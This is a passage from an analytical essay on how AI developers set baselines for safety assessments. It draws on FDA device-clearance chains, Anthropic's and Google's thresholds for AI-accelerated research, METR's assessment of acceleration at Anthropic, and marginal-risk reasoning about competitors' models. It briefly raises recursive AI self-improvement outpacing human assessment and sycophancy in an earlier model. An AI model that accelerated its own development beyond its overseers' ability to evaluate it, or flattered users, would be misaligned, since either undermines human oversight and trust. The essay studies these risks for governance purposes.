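These are good reasons to replace a baseline at some point, but not at every release. A full assessment is a natural time to do this, because reviewers have just examined the new model and can explain why the accumulated change is acceptable.

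### Chains of medical device clearances

US medical device regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared the same way.

According to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a manufacturer that significantly changes its own device must apply again, although the agency and manufacturers sometimes interpret "significant" differently. A companion guide, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), applies the same test to software and counts improvements as well as harms. Fixing a known risk would therefore probably require a new application.

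The FDA uses a last-assessed baseline for these changes. In draft guidance, it told manufacturers that they could make several changes without applying for clearance, but that they should compare the device with the most recently cleared version each time. According to AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a law firm's summary of the 2017 rules, manufacturers should consider multiple changes separately and together. Five small changes to an infusion pump could therefore require an application even if none would alone.

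Manufacturers also had to document the changes they didn't submit. FDA investigators could ask to see these records, so they could check whether a company had added up its changes correctly.

Once the FDA clears a changed device, that device becomes the new baseline, and other manufacturers can use it as a predicate. The clearance is based on a comparison with an earlier device and may not involve a clinical trial. A last-assessed baseline can then behave like a rolling one, because the FDA mainly checks whether each new device is as good as the last.

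*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain. In July 2008, the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal hip socket made by DePuy, without a clinical study. The chain behind it went back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 other socket components. About 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in August 2010.

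The manufacturer had combined features from several predicates. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that the implant's surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size each resembled an earlier device, but no earlier device had all three. An AI developer could make the same mistake by comparing a new model's biology skills with one reference model and its access to tools with another. The EU Code of Practice partly guards against this by requiring the developer to compare both with the same reference model for each risk.

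The chain ended with three hip implants from before 1976, which manufacturers had long since discontinued because so many patients needed another operation. A fixed baseline might not have prevented the failure, because even if the FDA had compared the ASR XL directly with those three implants, it might have found the new device no worse. The FDA needed evidence that the implant was safe in its own right, and Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem.

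A withdrawn device could still serve as a predicate if its manufacturer had recalled it voluntarily. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) notes that only an FDA order or a court finding would rule it out. According to RAPS, the head of the FDA's device centre said in 2012 the agency was legally required to approve devices that cited an eligible predicate. The EU Code is stricter because a reference model can lose its status.

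Researchers examined the ASR XL because it failed, so this one case can't show how often long chains cause harm. But long chains are not unusual. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared through this process from 2013 to 2015. It found 771 links among 477 meshes, and some trails ended early because the public records did not name the predicate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* lists hip implants and surgical meshes among the devices whose failures researchers have partly blamed on repeated clearance of slightly different devices.

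Medical AI now depends on similar chains. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024, 159 of which it cleared through the 510(k) process. Of the 141 different predicates they could identify, 137 had gone through the same process, and 91 were AI devices.

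The typical predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. If other generations of devices follow the same pattern, a line of products could go through four or five comparisons in a decade. Only 14 of the 141 predicates supported more than one new device in 2024. The baseline therefore moves quickly, although a recent predicate may be a better comparison for current technology than an old one.

Almarie and colleagues did not measure whether performance fell along these chains. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, and without both figures for each generation, nobody outside the company or the FDA can add up the changes.

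Speed may be why manufacturers prefer comparisons. In the study, the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear a device through the 510(k) process, compared with 372 days for its De Novo process, which reviews new types of device that have no suitable predicate. Part of the difference may be because De Novo devices are more novel.

### Using two baselines at once

A developer can combine a rolling baseline with an older one. Suppose an update triggers a full assessment if it raises the rate of dangerous help by more than half a percentage point from the current version, or by more than one point from the last-assessed version. If the last-assessed rate was 1%, the first two updates could take it to 2%, and any further increase would trigger an assessment. An update that raised the rate from 1.2% to 1.9% would also trigger one, because the increase of 0.7 points is over the half-point limit,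 even though the total increase is still under one point.

Comparing a new version with the older baseline catches slow decline, and comparing it with the current baseline catches the loss of recent improvements. For fuller protection, a developer could also compare each model with the safest version so far.

Feng and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which each update had to be acceptable compared with every version the policy had already approved. In the simulation designed to cause bio-creep, both measures stayed at about 78%. In the simulation where a fixed baseline performed badly, they reached 80%, about the same as with a rolling baseline.

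A developer can compare a new model with every earlier version without rerunning the old ones, by testing the new model once and comparing its answers with stored answers to the same questions. However, a developer that keeps reusing those questions may gradually tailor its models to them, so it also needs to add new questions and run the old models on them.

Comparing each proposal with every earlier version can also delay improvements. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were each four points better than the version in use, and the software ended at about 80% under both this policy and a rolling baseline. Its average score over the whole simulation was about 75% under this policy and 77% with a rolling baseline, because this policy required stronger evidence for each approval.

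### Cumulative limits

A developer can instead keep a running total of drift since the last full assessment and carry out a new one when the total reaches a limit. For effective compute, the developer multiplies the increases, so two releases that each triple compute give a ninefold total, which exceeds a fourfold limit. For scores, the developer adds the gains and losses. If the measurements were perfect, the total would match a direct comparison with the last-assessed model.

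Measurement errors build up in a running total. If a developer uses new questions for each of ten comparisons, and each comparison has a standard error of one point, the total has a standard error of √10, or about 3.2 points. A direct comparison of the first and last models on 1,000 questions would have a standard error of about two points, even if the models disagreed on 40% of the questions. A running total is therefore most useful when the old model is no longer available.

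The developer can also limit the chance of a wrong approval across a series of updates. Feng and colleagues gave their policy an error budget of at most 0.2 bad approvals, on average, over any 15 time points. Each proposal used part of the budget, which became available again once the proposal's test fell outside this window.

Feng and colleagues also tested a form of the policy that let the manufacturer earn back some of the budget by proving that a new version was better than a separate benchmark. Without a way to earn it back, the budget would eventually run out and the policy could hardly approve anything. The benchmark moved only after a new version was proven better, so the manufacturer couldn't earn credit by switching back and forth between two almost equal versions.

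These guarantees depend on conditions staying fairly stable. In a simulation where the patients changed so much that different versions were best at different times, a policy with an error budget averaged about 69% on both measures, compared with 71% for keeping the original software. A similar problem could arise for a chatbot if people began using it for very different purposes, because old tests would no longer show which version was safer.

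### Expiry dates

If assessments have an expiry date, the developer must do a new full assessment after a set time, however little drift it has measured. At 35-fold growth in effective compute a year, a new release with three times the effective compute of the last one arrives about every 3.7 months. If each assessment expired after six months, the developer would have to assess the second and fourth releases in the earlier example, even with a rolling baseline.

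The right expiry period depends on the speed of progress. Feng and colleagues concluded that automatic approvals can't control errors indefinitely without seriously delaying improvements, and suggested that experts might review medical software every couple of years. If a frontier model's effective compute grew 35-fold a year, it would grow more than 1,200-fold in two years. So an expiry date is best used as a backstop to a trigger based on measured drift.

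A baseline's expiry period should run from the last assessment that examined a model's risks directly, and a comparison with another model should not restart it. A rule that no predicate could be more than five years old would have excluded the pre-1976 hip implants from direct comparisons, but it would still have allowed a chain in which every device was compared with a recent one.

### Preserved old models

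Most of these remedies work better if the developer can still run its old models. Stored answers are enough to repeat an old comparison, but they can't show how an old model would have responded to a new test. For example, if researchers had designed the first good test for sycophancy after OpenAI retired the original GPT-4o, the company would have needed a working copy of it to find out how much later versions had changed.

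Running an old model is harder than storing it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running it may require software and chips that the developer no longer uses. The developer also has to preserve the system prompt, safety filters and tools, since these affect behaviour as much as the weights do. Even then, it should retest the model on current hardware, because new hardware or software can change some results.

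A preserved model also needs protection from theft, particularly if it has had no safety training and is kept for measuring dangerous abilities. To compare a new release with all three kinds of baseline, the developer would only need to keep the original, each fully assessed model and the version now in use.

Companies that build products on another firm's closed model can't preserve it themselves. They can save its answers to a fixed set of questions, but once the developer withdraws the model, they can't test it again. Developers could help by keeping retired models available to customers and outside evaluators for testing.

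## Baselines set by tests, rates of progress and competitors' models

Measured drift depends on the test as well as the models, so a developer that preserves an old model can still lose its baseline if the test changes. Some safety policies also use baselines other than an earlier model. Anthropic and Google each set one capability threshold by how much faster AI is progressing than it used to, and several companies consider what competitors have already released when they decide how much risk to accept.

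### Revised tests

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. In March, METR corrected its calculations, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. If the full cut applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would be 256 minutes, lower than before either change.

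Suppose a developer reviews any model whose time horizon is at least 15% longer than the baseline model's. The baseline scored 289 minutes on the old tasks, and a new model scores 350 on the revised ones. The gain appears to be 21%, so the developer starts a review. But the baseline would score 320 on the revised tasks, so the real gain is about 9%. Missing a real gain is more dangerous. If a correction lowers scores by 20%, a new model that would have scored 400 minutes scores 320. It appears to match a baseline that scored 320 before the correction, but it is really 25% ahead.

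When a test is revised, the developer needs to compare the new model and the baseline model on the same version. A single conversion factor between versions won't work, because a revision can affect some models more than others. Extra coding tasks, for example, favour models that are good at coding. If only the calculation has changed, the developer can recalculate the baseline model's score from stored results. If the tasks have changed, it has to either run the baseline model again or compare the two models only on tasks that appear in both versions, which is less precise.

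Any alert level expressed as a score also needs adjusting. The alert level on the imaginary biology exam was 60. If a harder edition lowers every score by 8 points, a model that would have scored 64 scores 56 and sets off no alert.

### What saturated tests hide

As models approach full marks, the same improvement produces a smaller change in score. A common way to describe this is to give each model an ability *θ* and each test a difficulty *b*, so that the expected score is

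*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

If *θ* rises by 1, a model that scored 50% will score 73%, but a model that scored 95% will score only 98%. A ten-point review trigger would catch the first improvement and miss the second.

When a test saturates, developers usually switch to a harder one. They can measure the improvement that the saturated test missed if they also run the old model on the new test. If they test only the newest model and record its score as the starting point, they never measure that improvement and have in effect adopted a rolling baseline, even if their policy requires a last-assessed one.

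Another solution is to combine many tests of different difficulty into one index. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places results from many benchmarks on a common scale. An index takes longer to saturate than a single test, but adding new benchmarks can change the scores of old models, so a developer comparing two models should take both scores from the same edition of the index.

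### Updated graders

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, and a new grader may judge the same answers differently. Let *r* be the true share of answers that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are dangerous. A grader that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers gives a measured rate of about 4%. A better grader that catches 90%, with the same rate of false alarms, gives about 5.5%. If the policy allows a rise of only one percentage point, switching to the better grader would require the developer to review a model that hadn't changed.

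Switching to a weaker grader can hide a real change. If the developer switched from the better grader to the weaker one while the true rate rose from 5% to 8%, the measured rate would rise only from about 5.5% to 5.7%.

A change of grader is easier to fix than a change of tasks, because the developer can have the new grader mark the old model's stored answers without running the old model. The developer should also keep a set of human-graded answers to check whether the new grader is better or merely stricter. A developer that rents its grader from another company should grade both models' answers at the same time, because the grader might change between separate rounds.

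### Anthropic's test for a doubled rate of progress

AI could speed up its own development so much that developers have too little time to assess each new model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a capability threshold for this risk. Anthropic crosses it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

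For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate of two baselines. One is the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has actually seen without such a contribution, over at least three generations of models. If *E* is the expected rate and *H* the fastest historical rate, the current rate *R* must satisfy

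*R* ≥ 2 × max(*E*, *H*)

It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would therefore produce an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which may not double the rate of progress.

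The baseline has changed twice since February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic said readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) removed that ambiguity but also dropped the dates, leaving only the comparison with the rate of progress expected without AI. The company added the historical comparison in July.

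The July change matters if progress would otherwise be slowing. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and still does, but would now rise by only 5 without AI's help because other sources of progress are shrinking. Under version 3.1, the current rise could be enough to cross the threshold, because it is twice the rate expected without AI's help. The index would have to rise by 20 points a year to cross the threshold under version 3.4.

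Anthropic argues that in such a case the trend might continue unchanged, because AI would only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. This is reasonable for a threshold about speed, but half the company's progress would already come from AI, so a flaw in those systems could do a lot of damage. Anthropic would have to address that risk through its separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The July version also made the threshold harder to cross by requiring that continuing the trend seem "likely" to lead to greater acceleration, rather than only that it "could", as in version 3.1.

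### Why the comparison period matters

Suppose the rate of progress rises 1.4-fold every year. A company that compares each year with the one before will always find a 1.4-fold rise and never a doubling. But progress will be 1.96 times as fast as the original rate after two years and 2.7 times as fast after three.

Anthropic's test avoids this problem in principle, because years in which AI contributed significantly to research can't become part of the historical baseline. But Anthropic has to decide when that contribution became significant. If it picks a date one year later in this example, the baseline is 1.4 times higher, and progress has to reach 2.8 times the original rate to count as double. The third year, at 2.7 times, would fall just short. The expected rate is even harder to check, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

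Google's equivalent threshold is vaguer. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Google replaced this with "historical rates" that September, and the phrase remains in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

"Historical rates" most naturally means rates before AI began to speed up research, and Google may well read it that way. But last year's rate is historical too, so in the example above Google could describe the third year's progress as either 2.7 or 1.4 times the historical rate, depending on the years it chose. A period such as 2020–2024 also becomes a worse baseline as spending on compute and research changes.

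The September revision made another change to the same sentence. A model used to reach the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress to this extent, but now it must have been used that way. Google can therefore confirm that a model has reached this threshold only after progress has sped up, which leaves less time to respond. Google's alert thresholds should give earlier warning, and a second threshold still covers models that can fully automate a research team's work.

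### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

Anthropic reported in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and the company said external testing supported this conclusion.

Six weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the results of an 11-week investigation. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to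 AI.

A doubling lies within that range, so the estimate neither confirms nor rules out that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The choice of baseline adds uncertainty. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI tools were already speeding up research then, progress is now more than 1.9 times as fast as it would be without them. But Anthropic's test uses the fastest extended period on record as its baseline, and if some earlier period was faster than the average over METR's baseline, the multiple for Anthropic's test is lower.

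The estimate also depends on which models the company counts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. He reports that Anthropic's system cards gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for a Haiku model, and that including recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 times. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore miss an acceleration that the company can see.

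The investigation also shows why Anthropic distinguishes productivity from progress. Employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet capabilities were improving only about twice as fast as before. The productivity estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. Even if it is right, steps that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish, can still hold up research.

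Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the threshold has probably been crossed already, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

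Other researchers will struggle to settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying they avoided giving competitors a guide to moving faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. To check a baseline like this one, outsiders need to see the data behind both the old rate and the new one.

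### Competitors' models and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a company's model adds to the risk from models other companies have released. Suppose attackers have a 4% chance of causing a disaster this year using a competitor's model, and a 4.5% chance if a second company releases a similar one. The absolute risk is then 4.5%, but the second company can say its release adds only half a percentage point.

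A marginal risk argument differs from the EU Code's comparison with a safe reference model. Under the Code, the reference model's developer must normally have shown that the model's risk is acceptable. In a marginal risk argument, the competitor's model may be dangerous, and the more dangerous it is, the less risk another model may seem to add.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Its current policy instead separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic can also justify continuing partly on the grounds of marginal risk, even when it considers the absolute risk from AI across the industry to be high.

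Some of Anthropic's commitments about its most capable models depend directly on competitors. If one of its models crosses the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own work until it can.

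A similar clause in OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

Google considers other companies' models when deciding whether a release is acceptable. If a non-Google model is equally capable and has weaker protections against misuse, Google judges its own release less likely to add materially to the risk. It can also lower its recommended security for a model's weights if similar public models have weaker security. An earlier version of the policy, from February 2025, based the comparison on whether similar models were known to have caused harm. It referred to widely available models that had "not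 demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks".

Google and Anthropic still use fixed baselines to decide whether some abilities are dangerous. Google measures the harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic asks whether a team would otherwise need a rare specialist, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under these definitions, a competitor's release therefore can't make a model count as less capable, but it can affect whether the company considers the model acceptable to release.

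### The case for comparing with competitors

The main argument is that one company's restraint may achieve little if others don't follow. If an equally capable model is free to download, attackers who can't use Anthropic's model can use the free one instead, while everyone else loses the benefits of Anthropic's. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It said in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

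An explicit clause may also be more honest than an absolute promise that the company would break under pressure. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, notes that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI also prefers honesty about these constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

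### When each developer cites the others

The main objection is that every developer can make the same argument. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of disaster is zero if neither company releases its model, 4% if one does, and 4.5% if both do. Once both models are public, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point. These marginal risks add up to one percentage point, so neither company's analysis accounts for the other 3.5 points of the risk they created together.

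Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It is hard to decide which of these risks are unavoidable. A competitor can't recall weights it has published, but it can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, or give it better safeguards. If both companies would be willing to agree to stronger protections, each makes an agreement less likely by treating the other's weak protections as unavoidable.

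Successive releases make this worse. If each company accepts a model slightly riskier than its competitor's latest, the industry has a rolling baseline, and small increases in risk can accumulate as they do between versions of one company's model. No company could detect the problem from its own record of last-assessed models, because each increase would look small compared with what was already on the market.

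Companies also know much less about competitors' models than about their own. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. It might underestimate the protections on a competitor's model and wrongly conclude that its own release adds little risk.

### Disclosure and board approval

Anthropic's Risk Reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each kind of threat after safeguards, and must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company thinks its own contribution is small. If the company relies on marginal risk when the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', how this affected its decision and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

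When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to continue, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, as well as the chief executive and the safety officer. This brings in people who are less involved in releasing models, but the company still decides whether marginal risk played a large enough role to require their approval. The policy also sets no level of absolute risk above which the board and trust must refuse approval.

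OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than a competitor would keep two companies that both followed it from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards, because neither could drop to the other's level. It does less to stop a race started by a third company with no safeguards, since almost any safeguard would be more protective than none.

Stating absolute risk is the most useful of these measures if companies use the same fixed baseline, such as a world without generative AI. In the example, both reports would then give a total risk of 4.5%, and readers could see the 3.5 points that the marginal analyses left out. Regulators could also ask what the risk would be if every developer adopted the same safeguards, which no company can work out from its own release alone.
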